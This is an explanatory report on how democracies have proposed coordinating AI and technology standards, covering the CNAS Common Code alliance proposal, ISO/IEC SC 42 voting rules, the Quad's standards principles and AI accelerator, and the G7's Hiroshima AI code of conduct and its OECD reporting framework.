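# Proposals for democracies to coordinate AI standards: the CNAS Common Code report, the Quad and the G7

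## How AI standards are made, and the alliance that the Common Code report proposed in 2020

A technical standard is an agreed document on how to build, test or manage a product, process or system. Engineers use standards to make equipment from different makers work together, and buyers use them to check sellers' claims. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Since 2020, think tanks and governments have proposed that democracies act together on standards for artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies, largely because China's role in the bodies that write them has grown.

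Allies can act together by coordinating inside the international standards bodies, where China is also a member, by agreeing codes among themselves outside those bodies, or by favouring each other's suppliers. The proposals tend to mix these up, although the case for each is different. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published one early and detailed proposal, *Common Code*, on 21 October 2020.

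### How SC 42 writes a standard

Most international work on AI standards runs through SC 42, a joint subcommittee of two Geneva organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42, formally ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, first met in April 2018. Its standards include ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, which sets requirements for how the organisation behind a model assigns responsibility for an AI system, assesses its risks, and finds and corrects problems. It sets no threshold for how accurate or safe a model must be. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), the same month *Common Code* came out.

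SC 42's members are national bodies, the organisations that represent their countries in ISO or IEC. Diab (2023), in *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, counted 37 participating members and 23 observers, with about 250 delegates and experts at the October meeting. The United States provides the chair and the secretariat, and a Chinese expert leads one of the working groups.

The rules come from the ISO/IEC Directives. A new edition took effect on 5 October 2026, following the timetable that Rossi (2026) sent to committees in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. The new edition gives each country one vote (ISO/IEC, 2026). A new project in a committee of SC 42's size needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five of them must supply experts. The experts then write the draft in a working group, acting in a personal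 capacity rather than as spokespeople for their countries. National bodies comment on successive drafts until the chair finds consensus, which does not require unanimity but does require that no important part of the interests concerned maintains its opposition on a point of substance.

The draft then goes to a formal vote, open to every national body, including those outside SC 42. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes submitted without technical comments.

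This procedure matters in trade law because the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade normally requires governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that does so has a strong defence against the charge that its rules are disguised protectionism. The WTO committee in charge has set out six principles for deciding which standards qualify as international: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and attention to the needs of developing countries. A standard that a few allies wrote for themselves would have trouble meeting these principles.

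### Ten countries and the EU

*Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati et al., 2020) called for a "technology alliance" of democracies. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer, worked on it at CNAS with Ainikki Riikonen and Monika Bochert. They worked with Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin and Shin Oya of the Asia-Pacific Initiative in Tokyo. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, funded the project with a grant. The team put a discussion draft online and held three video workshops between March and May 2020, timed for Washington, Tokyo and Berlin.

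The alliance would have ten voting members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union would be a core member without a vote. The alliance would operate without a treaty. A small secretariat would arrange meetings, and temporary groups of officials, company staff and academics would do the substantive work. Political leaders would meet once a year to set the direction.

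Each country would have one vote, but at the start every decision would need consensus. Rasser and colleagues feared that a looser rule would mean a return to quarrelsome, case-by-case decisions. Requiring consensus would let any one of the ten countries block the rest, and they concede elsewhere that the EU and the United States were divided over data governance. They suggested that once the group had proved itself, a few members could start a project alone and let others join later.

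Standards were one of four priorities for this alliance. The other three were safer supply chains, controls on technology exports (above all on chipmaking machines), and joint funding for digital infrastructure in poorer countries. These three come much closer to favouring allied suppliers than the proposals on standards do.

The Common Code report proposed a new alliance rather than relying on the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. It considered the G7 closest to the right size, but objected that the group lacked key members and that reshaping it around technology would take it far from its original purpose. The last objection is not very strong, because the report's own appendix records that G7 technology ministers had agreed in May 2020 to form a Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, so the group was already starting to work on AI.

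The Common Code report left India out for a different reason. India's tradition of nonalignment and informal conversations with Indian officials in March 2020 indicated that it would probably not want to be a founder. The report named it as the logical candidate for later membership. India was readier for some of this work than the report suggested, since within a year it had agreed to joint principles on technology with the other members of the Quad, Australia, Japan and the United States.

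In May 2020, according to press reports, the British government was already considering a rival group, the "Democracy 10", made up of the G7 countries plus Australia, India and South Korea. Its main aim was to support alternatives to Chinese suppliers of equipment for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. The voting membership in *Common Code* is the same, except that the Netherlands replaces India. The Netherlands was probably included more for its role in chip-making than for its role in standards. Rasser and colleagues point out that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States produce 90 per cent of the world's chip-making equipment, so export controls could hardly work without the Dutch.

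### The complaint about 5G and the remedies

Recommendation 11 is to "reclaim the integrity of international standards-setting". Rasser and colleagues say that more participation by Chinese firms should be welcome in itself, but they object to the way the Chinese government ties standards work to its industrial policy. Their example is 5G. Participants traditionally chose between competing technologies on merit, they write, but Chinese policy often required Chinese representatives to back a contender picked in advance. The government also subsidised companies to take part, which encouraged them to submit as many proposals as they could. By their account, this led to bloc voting, a very large number of Chinese contributions, and a much bigger share for the equipment maker Huawei of the patents essential to building 5G equipment.

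The evidence for this is thin. *Common Code* cites only an opinion article in the *Los Angeles Times* by Anja Manuel and Melanie Hart, and Manuel had been campaigning for a "Tech 10" of democracies since 2019. Better evidence may exist elsewhere, but the report contains no voting records, no count of subsidised delegates, and nothing that would separate the effect of instructed votes on Huawei's patents from the effect of Huawei's own research.

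It is also unclear how far the complaint applies to AI. Telling several firms to vote the same way helps where each firm has a vote, but in SC 42 China has one vote, however many companies it sends. Instructions and subsidies could still matter earlier, in the working groups, where experts write the text and a country with more experts can propose more of it. Following a government's orders seems to conflict with the rule that experts act in a personal capacity. A committee can also cap the number of experts that each member appoints, which is a partial safeguard.

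Under Recommendation 11, members of the alliance should first make sure that companies from democracies can afford to send full delegations and submit "the broadest possible portfolio of technologies". Second, they should push to reform the standards bodies so that bloc voting becomes impossible. Third, in a proposal borrowed from the infrastructure plan, they should invest together in developing countries' digital networks so that Chinese standards do not arrive there with Chinese equipment.

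Under the first remedy, governments would help companies attend standards meetings, and the companies would submit as much as possible. This closely resembles the conduct it is meant to correct. If subsidised attendance distorts a process that should be decided on merit, a second set of subsidies would not obviously correct the distortion. The subsidies could still be defended as levelling the field, since small firms in democracies do find the meetings expensive.

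Common Code gives almost no detail on the second remedy and does not name a rule to change. The voting rules already exclude proxy votes, and ISO/IEC forbid members to circulate their positions on the official systems while a ballot is open. These rules do not stop two countries from agreeing beforehand how each will vote, and it is difficult to see how any rule could. Countries with similar industries will often vote alike for good technical reasons, so an outsider could not tell from the tally whether they had coordinated.

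Still, both remedies apply inside organisations to which China belongs. *Common Code* calls complete decoupling from China impractical and counterproductive, and it aims to make the international process work as it is meant to rather than to create a separate set of democratic standards. However, in a few sentences of its longer-term agenda, it suggests that the allies consider developing their own alternative to "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols that Chinese companies and government entities had put forward and that might have given states more control over the flow of information. The report's preference for shared standards might therefore give way in cases like this.

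Under Recommendation 12, the allies would agree among themselves, outside the standards bodies, on norms for how governments and companies may use technology, starting with surveillance and in particular facial recognition. They would settle how such systems fit into existing law, what due process people should have, and which uses are acceptable or intolerable. They would then promote these norms abroad and act against violations, for which they could use export controls and sanctions. The norms would settle questions such as whether police may use facial recognition at a demonstration, which a technical standard for measuring the system's error rate would not address.

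### What 66 replies can show

Common Code says that the project revealed widespread support for its approach. Part of the evidence is a survey, open from 14 April to 11 May 2020, which went to 643 people in government, industry, universities and think tanks. Of the 66 who replied, 40 were in the United States, 23 in Europe (ten of them in Germany) and three in Asia and the Pacific. Nobody replied from Canada, France or South Korea, three of the alliance's ten proposed voting members.

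One question was whether respondents saw a need for a new grouping to coordinate technology policy among like-minded democracies.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Yes, urgently needed in principle | 37 |
| Beneficial, but not a priority | 13 |
| No, effective channels exist | 0 |
| Other | 2 |
| Skipped the question | 14 |

That puts support for urgency at 71 per cent of those who answered and just under 6 per cent of everyone who received the survey. Neither figure measures opinion in the countries concerned, or even among their officials, because the organisers chose the recipients and people who care about an idea are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The wording also partly explains why nobody answered "no". The only negative answer on offer was that effective channels already existed, so anyone who opposed the alliance for another reason had to choose "other".

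One respondent rejected the purpose of the project outright as a technological decoupling from China, which they considered perhaps common sense in American politics but against European interests. They wrote that it would help more if the United States stopped withdrawing from organisations that set standards and norms, where "agreement has to be found with China, not against China". A comment at the end of the survey similarly said that China cannot be avoided in technology and should be involved.

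Rasser and colleagues would answer that they do not want full decoupling, and that competing with China need not be the main purpose. This answer is weak on export controls, which aim to keep China behind. It is better on standards, because Recommendation 11 leaves China its seat and vote. But the recommendation does not suggest that the allies talk to China about the conduct they object to, and a reform of ISO voting rules could hardly succeed without such talks.

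A small sample like this can show which ideas were current in a particular policy circle. Respondents cared more about standards than about export controls. When asked how pressing the gaps in existing organisations were, 29 rated the need in norms and standards "very high", compared with 15 for protecting technology and 15 for pooling resources. They also favoured consensus less strongly than the Common Code report did. Of the 48 who said how the alliance should take decisions, 20 preferred some form of majority vote, 15 chose consensus with a right to abstain, and one wanted unanimity.

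### Can allies organise against bloc voting?

Recommendation 11 calls for ten governments to work "in concert" to stop countries from voting as a bloc. If bloc voting is wrong because members decide the result by agreement among themselves rather than on technical merit, an alliance of ten could do the same on a larger scale than China, which has one vote in SC 42.

By voting together, the ten alliance countries could often block a standard in SC 42, but they could never adopt one alone. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members and 16 observers in the committee. Suppose that all ten were participating members and voted against a draft under the present rule. If only the 31 participating members voted, the ten would cast 32 per cent of the votes, well over the one-quarter limit on votes against. If the observers also voted, the alliance's share would fall to 21 per cent and the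 draft would pass, because the other 21 participating members just reach two-thirds. To pass their own draft in a vote of the 31, the ten would need 14 more votes in favour, because no more than seven members could vote against.

The best defence of the proposal is that allies can coordinate without agreeing on how to vote. They can pay for travel, train experts, share information about upcoming work and press together for fairer rules, while each national body still judges the drafts for itself. Recommendation 11 supports this reading because it refers to a broad portfolio of technologies. Such a portfolio would include rival candidates from many companies, some of which would lose to each other, whereas the complaint about China was that its whole delegation backed one candidate. Governments also could not simply order the votes, because the American member, the American National Standards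 Institute, is a private organisation, and the Directives call for every national body to form its position from all the interests in its country.

That defence works better for the technical parts of a standard than for values. *Common Code* argues that democracies perform badly in standards bodies because they have not agreed among themselves, and it favours a "critical mass" behind common positions. It also says that Chinese firms were trying to shape facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. If a draft standard on facial recognition came up there, governments that had already settled their norms under Recommendation 12 would arrive with a shared position and want their delegates to hold it. They would then be hard to distinguish from a bloc, except that they had reached their position by open debate between democracies and believed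 it to be right. The practical test would be whether a member whose own experts disagreed could vote the other way without repercussions, and *Common Code* offers no assurance on that.

### What became of the proposal

Governments never set up the ten-country alliance. The closest transatlantic body to it was the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which leaders launched at a summit in Brussels in June 2021, as Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?* recounts. CEPA, a Washington think tank, traces the TTC to a European suggestion that the first Trump administration had ignored. The Europeans mainly wanted to keep trade talks open without the risks of negotiating a full free trade deal. The TTC did not grow directly out of *Common Code*.

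It was also a much narrower body. Its only members were the United States and the EU, and *Common Code* had given the EU no vote. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were not part of it. One of its founding goals was to cooperate on "compatible and international standards development", according to *U.S.-EU Collaboration on Trade Issues Has Yet to Yield Substantial Deliverables*, an assessment of its first two years by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

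The council met in Leuven in April 2024, before elections in the EU and the US, and Eunews (2024) reported that the European Commission revealed nothing about the council's future. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, a March 2025 bulletin from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), called an end to the meetings the most likely outcome. It also noted that the EU had been reluctant to turn the council into an anti-China format. The dissenting survey respondent had said something similar about European interests five years earlier.

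By May 2025 the French think tank Institut Montaigne was calling the council "effectively dormant", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Think Tank* (2025). Trade relations have since given neither side much reason to revive it. Bloomberg Government's *EU Halts US Trade Deal as Tariff Turmoil Creates Uncertainty* (2026) reported that in February 2026 EU lawmakers suspended work on approving a trade deal with the United States until President Trump settled his tariff plans.

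## The Quad's principles on technology standards and its turn to AI access and supply chains

The Quad put technical standards on its agenda three months before the United States and the EU launched their council. Australia, India, Japan and the United States run the group without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. It began with relief work after the 2004 tsunami, as India's Ministry of External Affairs recounts in *Quad* (2026). Officials met in 2007 and not again until 2017, and leaders began meeting in 2021. India was a full partner from the start, although *Common Code* had expected it to stay out of a founding group.

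The leaders held their first summit online on 12 March 2021. They set up a working group on critical and emerging technologies, the Quad's term for AI, advanced telecommunications, semiconductors, quantum computing, biotechnology and similar fields. Its tasks included helping the four countries' standards bodies coordinate.

### From a working group to a first set of principles

The Quad's leaders met in Washington on 24 September 2021 and issued principles on how to design, develop, govern and use technology. In the only clause on standards, the Quad (2021) backed "industry-led, consensus-based multi-stakeholder approaches" to developing them internationally. The rest of the text makes it clearer whom the four countries had in mind, since it condemns the use of technology for "authoritarian surveillance and oppression". It also calls for close cooperation on supply chains with allies and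 partners "who share our values". The Quad therefore already supported shared international standards while preferring friendly suppliers.

Another clause allows state incentives for technology as long as governments award them transparently. The four could therefore object to China's subsidies only if they were hidden or rewarded something other than the best technical solution.

At the same summit the leaders announced contact groups on standards for AI and for advanced communications. In 2022 they added an International Standards Cooperation Network, partly to cooperate more closely in the International Telecommunication Union, where China is also a member. By 2024 a standards subgroup had started dialogues between officials and outside experts on AI and on advanced communications.

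It is hard to say what the AI strand of this work produced. India's Ministry of External Affairs keeps a list of key Quad documents, which runs to 30 June 2026. It contains no AI standard, no joint comment on a draft and no report from the AI dialogue. The only entry the ministry credits to the technology working group is a May 2023 security report on Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks with open interfaces so that an operator can combine radio equipment from several makers. The list does not rule out informal coordination, because delegates who conferred before an SC 42 meeting would leave no public record for outsiders to check.

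### The 2023 principles, clause by clause

The Quad leaders adopted a second text, the *Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards*, in Hiroshima on 20 May 2023. The principles deal only with standards and are voluntary. They are meant for governments and the organisations that write standards, name no country, and end with an invitation to all other nations to join. China could in theory sign up, although according to the preamble, "shared democratic values" should shape these technologies.

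The opening clauses support industry-led, consensus-based standards work. A footnote extends "industry" to cover universities, non-governmental organisations, civil society and standards organisations. The clauses answer the main complaint in *Common Code*, that Chinese delegations act on government instructions. But industry leadership describes some Quad members better than others. The American and Australian national bodies in ISO are private organisations, while India's is a statutory agency and Japan's is a committee attached to the economy ministry. If state involvement were itself the fault, India and Japan would share it, so the more defensible reading is that governments may run the national body but should not dictate its technical positions.

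The clause on technology transfer is also aimed at China. Under it, standards, "including voluntary ones", should not force companies to hand over their technology. American governments have long accused China of demanding this as a condition of access to its market, and the first Trump administration cited it as a reason for its 2018 tariffs. A standard could force such a transfer if a company had to disclose its source code or designs to be certified. Including voluntary standards matters because a large buyer, such as a government, can insist on a standard that no law requires.

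The Quad took a milder line on misuse than it had two years before. It said that standards should be set so that technology is not abused, and should not encourage activities that harm end users, but it no longer mentioned authoritarian surveillance. The new wording would be easier for a standards committee to work with, and for more governments to accept, but it leaves much more room for dispute about what counts as abuse. For example, a police force that uses facial recognition on a crowd will usually say that it is protecting people.

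Several clauses ask at least as much of the Quad as of China:

- The four affirm the WTO's six principles for international standards and its code of good practice for standards bodies. The code requires bodies that accept it to treat products from any WTO member no less favourably than domestic ones when they write standards. China has been a member since 2001.
- Organisations should coordinate so that international work "does not diverge, overlap or result in duplication". A Quad standard for AI risk management, written while SC 42 was working on the same subject, would be difficult to square with this. So would a Chinese national standard that departed from the international one without good reason.
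- Forums should be open and accessible, and the four encourage programmes that make it easier to take part. They do not limit this to participants from democracies.

Under these commitments, the Quad pursues its standards policy through the existing international bodies. The four countries can still favour one another's suppliers, because the WTO code covers how a standards body treats products, not whose mobile network a government pays for.

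The only clause in the principles specifically about AI supports "diverse and inclusive data sets". A system trained mostly on one group of people tends to work worse for others. American companies have had this problem with facial recognition, so the concern is not specific to China. The principles do not say how diverse a data set must be or how to measure its diversity, which a technical standard would have to specify.

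The principles also call for security by design, meaning that engineers build in protection from the start instead of adding it after a failure. They favor standards that prioritize privacy, safety and the management of unwanted bias. Western governments had raised security concerns about Chinese network equipment for years, but the security clause as written applies to every manufacturer. The principles have no monitoring body or complaints procedure, so if a government ignores them, critics can do no more than cite the text.

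### New Delhi, Atlanta and Manila

The Quad's foreign ministers still had standards on their agenda when they met in New Delhi on 26 May 2026. In their joint statement, they said that open architectures built on "sound technical standards" could make networks safer and reduce reliance on a single vendor (Quad, 2026). They planned work on standards for next-generation communications, a workshop on digital identity standards, and a meeting of officials and outside experts on training people for standards work.

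According to the Quad's *Factsheet* (2026) from the same meeting, the communications project mainly concerns 6G, the successor to 5G, and the digital identity workshop is to produce a technical "translation guide" so that governments and companies can recognise how each country applies its own standards. Such a guide leaves the four national systems in place and explains how their requirements correspond. This is less ambitious than a common standard, but probably more realistic for systems that already have very many users.

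AI came up in these projects as a technology to support, a reason to secure supply chains and a tool for farm research, but none of the projects was about AI standards.

The ministers met again in Atlanta on 31 October. They said they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance for access to trusted technology in the Indo-Pacific, including through a new AI accelerator, as Jha reported in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (2026). They did not say how much each country would pay or how the money would be distributed. They also planned to look for chokepoints in the supply of chips and AI hardware before these caused disruption, choose priority countries for cooperation on mobile networks, and continue mapping digital identity standards. The ministers criticised economic coercion and export restrictions but did not explicitly criticise China,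 as Shalal noted in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* (2026).

On 17 November the leaders met in Manila, their first summit since September 2024, and affirmed the accelerator, which is meant to coordinate and fund access to trusted AI, its deployment and related technical help (Quad, 2026). Their statement does not mention technical standards. This shows that the leaders did not think standards worth announcing, but not that the Quad has dropped the subject, since the statement is a short press release and the Atlanta meeting had kept some standards work going only two weeks earlier.

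The statement calls the scheme the "Super Intelligence Accelerator". According to a footnote, in Australia, India and Japan the term refers to artificial intelligence, so the accelerator is a programme for AI in general. The name implies nothing about how advanced the systems will be, although in writing on AI risk, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people in almost every field. The footnote gives no American definition, but the usage appears to be American, since the State Department also wrote of a "Super Intelligence" era in a press release that same week. The name is an odd choice for governments that had asked standards bodies not to diverge, because SC 42 published an agreed vocabulary for AI in 2022.

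The Manila statement does not define "trusted", the more important word in these texts. If the Quad tied its help to a published standard, any company that met it could qualify, wherever it came from, and a company that failed would know why. "Trusted" can also refer to a supplier's home country and that government's power over the supplier. This can matter because testing a product today cannot show what a government may order its maker to do next year. But a decision on those grounds favours allied suppliers, and the four members would need to defend it as security policy.

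### Pax Silica and its members

In New Delhi the Quad's ministers had also welcomed Pax Silica as "a pillar of our shared economic security agenda". Pax Silica is an American-led coalition that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries founded it in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. One was the EU, which signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

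Ten governments went further on 15 November, two days before the Manila summit, by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They were the four Quad members, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying what needs protection. It covers sensitive technologies, including software, materials and know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories proposed five working groups, none of them on technical standards. The groups would cover policies that favour innovation, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The declaration creates no treaty obligations or automatic trade bans, as Radar Digital pointed out in *U.S. and nine countries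 sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

Democracy is not a condition of membership, since hereditary rulers govern both Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories call themselves "aligned partners" rather than democracies. Only five of the ten voting members that *Common Code* proposed signed the San Francisco text. The five that did not were Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

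This makes sense for supply chains, because a country can be a dependable source of energy or capital without holding elections, and the United States hopes that sovereign wealth funds will invest alongside a planned Pax Silica fund. The same coalition would run into trouble if it tried to agree on how governments may use AI. *Common Code* proposed that its members settle norms on surveillance because they shared democratic values, and that reasoning does not apply to a group that includes the two Gulf monarchies. The Quad's ministers still called themselves "four leading democracies" in May, but the Manila statement does not mention democracy.

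*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that leaving China out will raise costs and slow innovation, but gives no figures. The declaration does not name China, although its passages on economic coercion and non-market practices repeat familiar complaints about Chinese policy. The commentary's argument is stronger against preferring allied suppliers, which does divide markets, than it would be against the 2023 principles, which do not change China's place in the standards bodies.

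### What the Quad can show for its work

Critics have long said that the Quad holds meetings and issues statements without much result. In May 2026 there were also doubts about whether it would survive. The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026) reported that India had been unable to host a leaders' summit because President Trump would not travel without a trade deal. The Quad has since held a summit in Manila, but that does not address the older criticism that its meetings achieve little.

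ORF America's *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement* judges the group more favorably, saying it has been working harder on fewer subjects, such as critical minerals, maritime security and undersea cables. The governments' own accounts give this view some support, as the table shows.

| Work | Latest reported result |
|---|---|
| Open RAN network in Palau | Governments reported the selection of trusted suppliers in February 2026 |
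| AI and robotics research for farming | Over $6 million in awards to six projects |
| Infrastructure fellowships | More than 2,000 provided |
| Digital identity standards | Workshop agreed in May 2026; mapping continuing in October |
| AI accelerator | Intended as one channel for over $85 million in aid; no breakdown by country |

The fellowships and research awards are real but modest for four economies of this size. The Palau project is the best test of the technology work because it applies an open technical approach to an actual network. The leaders announced it in May 2023, but choosing suppliers took nearly three years, and those suppliers still have to deliver a working service. The accelerator is too new to judge. Funding for Pax Silica is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into the fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations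 Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this had been appropriated or spent.

The criticism is stronger on AI standards. After five years the Quad has two sets of principles, some expert dialogues and no published technical result. This may be partly because the principles assign the drafting to industry and international bodies, so a Quad standard for AI would have been a kind of failure. Signs of success would be more Indian or Australian experts in SC 42's working groups, or a better draft because the four countries had consulted each other. The Quad has published no figures on either, though it could count the experts fairly easily.

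## The G7's standards framework and the Hiroshima AI Process

*Common Code* had judged the G7 the wrong forum for the alliance it proposed. Six months later, on 28 April 2021, G7 digital and technology ministers agreed a Framework for G7 Collaboration on Digital Technical Standards. It covers the internet, telecommunications and "emerging digital technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI. Like the Quad's principles, the framework supports industry-led work and the WTO's criteria, but it gives governments a larger role.

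### The 2021 framework and "government-imposed approaches"

Under the G7 framework, governments name points of contact who share information and coordinate with each other and with outside groups. They work with companies and other experts to track new proposals that could widely affect society. They also help civil society groups take part, for example by giving them places in national delegations. They encourage standards bodies to take account of existing principles, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies.

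In the same text, the ministers oppose "any government-imposed approaches that fundamentally seek to reshape" the standards system. They name no country, but commentators took them to mean China, and above all New IP, the redesign of the internet's protocols that had also worried Rasser and colleagues. Chatham House gives this interpretation in *Digital standards are key for protecting democracy* (2021). The London think tank was itself involved, having run a workshop with the British digital ministry to help the ministers prepare. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Internet Society and the consultant Dominique Lazanski agree in Techdirt's *G7 And Technical Standards* (2021). They add that New IP had already failed to get past the study group stage at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), so the framework cannot be credited with stopping it.

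The G7 governments, like the alliance in *Common Code*, can coordinate on standards and still oppose government-imposed ones if the only thing they object to is governments ordering delegates how to vote. Chatham House draws a similar distinction between a system in which only states decide, which it says China, Russia and Iran prefer, and one in which companies, engineers and civil society also have a say.

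The framework is much more open to the criticism that it brings politics into technical decisions. The ministers promise to contribute where a standard could affect "our shared values as open and democratic societies" or their shared prosperity, which is a political test. Komaitis and Lazanski object to this approach. They write that Western governments still support an open, market-driven process but increasingly look for ways to encourage the standards they consider strategically important. The European Commission goes further and formally asks European bodies to write standards in support of EU law.

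The G7 can use the word "fundamentally" to treat its own involvement as modest and China's as an attack on the system. The two do differ in degree, but the framework does not define the threshold. It is also hard to check what the governments do in practice. In November 2021 the UK G7 Presidency (2021) reported that the contact group was at work and had "identified standards of shared interest", but did not name them.

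### A code of conduct from Hiroshima

The G7 turned specifically to AI standards in 2023, under Japan's presidency. On 30 April, its digital ministers endorsed an action plan to promote "global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI". The G7 (2023) used "tools" to mean laws and voluntary frameworks, technical standards, and assurance techniques, which check that a system does what its maker claims.

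Interoperability in this sense means that the work a company does to satisfy one framework helps it satisfy another. The ministers accepted that their approaches might differ. But if two countries' laws accept the same standard method for measuring a system's error rate, for instance, a company can run the test once. The ministers therefore encouraged international AI standards, written through "private sector-led multistakeholder processes", and promised to help small firms and academics take part. At their Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders repeated the call for international technical standards. They also started the Hiroshima AI Process, which covers systems that generate text, images and other content.

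The G7 published the main product of the Hiroshima AI Process, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, on 30 October 2023. The code lists eleven voluntary actions. Under the code, developers should test their systems before release for dangers such as help with making weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. They should also publish what their systems can and cannot do, protect the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and help users identify AI-generated content.

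In Action 10 of the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, the G7 asks AI developers to "advance the development of and, where appropriate, adoption of international technical standards". The accompanying explanation mentions watermarking, testing methods, cybersecurity and public reporting. It singles out only one kind of standard for development, which is standards that help users distinguish AI-generated content from other content.

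### From a code to a standard, and back

The code is an example of allies agreeing on norms outside the standards bodies. The G7 took about five months, from the May summit to the end of October, while ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years, from October 2020 to December 2023. The G7 was faster partly because it involved fewer countries. China and India had no vote on the code, and no national body had to answer comments from 30 others.

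The code also lacks much of the detail a standard would need. It calls for testing "at several checkpoints" before and after release, but it does not specify a number, a method or a result that would count as failure, so auditors could not certify a company against it as they do against ISO/IEC 42001. The code would also have trouble qualifying as an international standard under the WTO's principles.

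A G7 country could still turn part of the code into a standard. Its national standards body would propose a project to SC 42, for example on test methods. If the members approved it, experts from any member country, including China, could work on the text. They might weaken or change what the G7 had agreed, but the result would have a much better claim to be international.

Standards can also help companies carry out the code. Action 5 calls for risk management policies and staff training, and a company that runs the management system in ISO/IEC 42001 already has much of this in place. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* mentions the G7's work in a passage on AI testing, just after saying that research needs to get into standards faster.

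### How companies report on the code

In March 2024 the G7 ministers planned tools for monitoring how organisations apply the code, with help from the OECD. After a pilot with 20 organisations, the OECD opened a public reporting framework on 7 February 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

An organisation fills in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. The first form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections. The questions ranged from how an organisation classifies and tests for risks to how it handles incidents, labels AI content and supports socially useful projects. OECD staff checked that the organisation was in an eligible jurisdiction, had answered every question and had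 provided working links, but they did not check whether the answers were true.

Three of the 39 questions were about international technical standards for risk evaluation, governance and marking AI content. A company could answer yes to each by following "best practices" instead of a standard.

The first round brought in 25 reports. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an OECD working paper on 20 of the reporting organisations, was fairly encouraging. According to the OECD's summary (2025), many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) pointed out that the answers varied widely, partly because the form was so unstructured. This is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to make companies' practices comparable.

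Version 2.0, released on 28 May 2026, was meant to fix this. According to the OECD (2026), the form is simpler and has different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications on them or only use them. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. The first version required a report at least every 12 months, but the OECD now only "invites" organisations to update theirs annually.

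By the end of November 2026, the OECD register held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had each reported in both years. Ten of the 35 new reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency. No organisation in China, or in G7 members Italy and the United Kingdom, had reported in either year.

More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new form, but six months later fewer than half had a new report in the register. The French developer Mistral AI was among those without one. The number of reports rose from 25 to 35, but many of the newcomers mainly use or adapt AI, such as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. The rise is therefore weak evidence about the developers of the most advanced systems, for whom the G7 wrote the code.

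### What the ministers kept and dropped

Later G7 texts deal less with technical standards for AI than the April 2023 declaration did, and more with reporting and adoption.

| Ministers' declaration | On technical standards | On AI governance frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Encourages international AI standards through private sector-led processes | Promotes interoperability between frameworks |
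| March 2024, Verona and Trento | Supports private sector-led standards for digital technologies in general | Repeats the aim of interoperability; plans monitoring of the code |
| December 2025, Montréal | Mentions "standards development" once, under supply chains | Recognises the reporting framework; seeks guidance for people who read the reports |
| May 2026, Paris | Welcomes the continuing work of the contact group on digital standards | Commends version 2.0; plans talks on comparing risk assessments |

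The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) kept the principle of the 2021 framework but no longer had a passage specifically on AI standards. It covered quantum technology in more detail, calling for agreed benchmarks, terminology and metrics.

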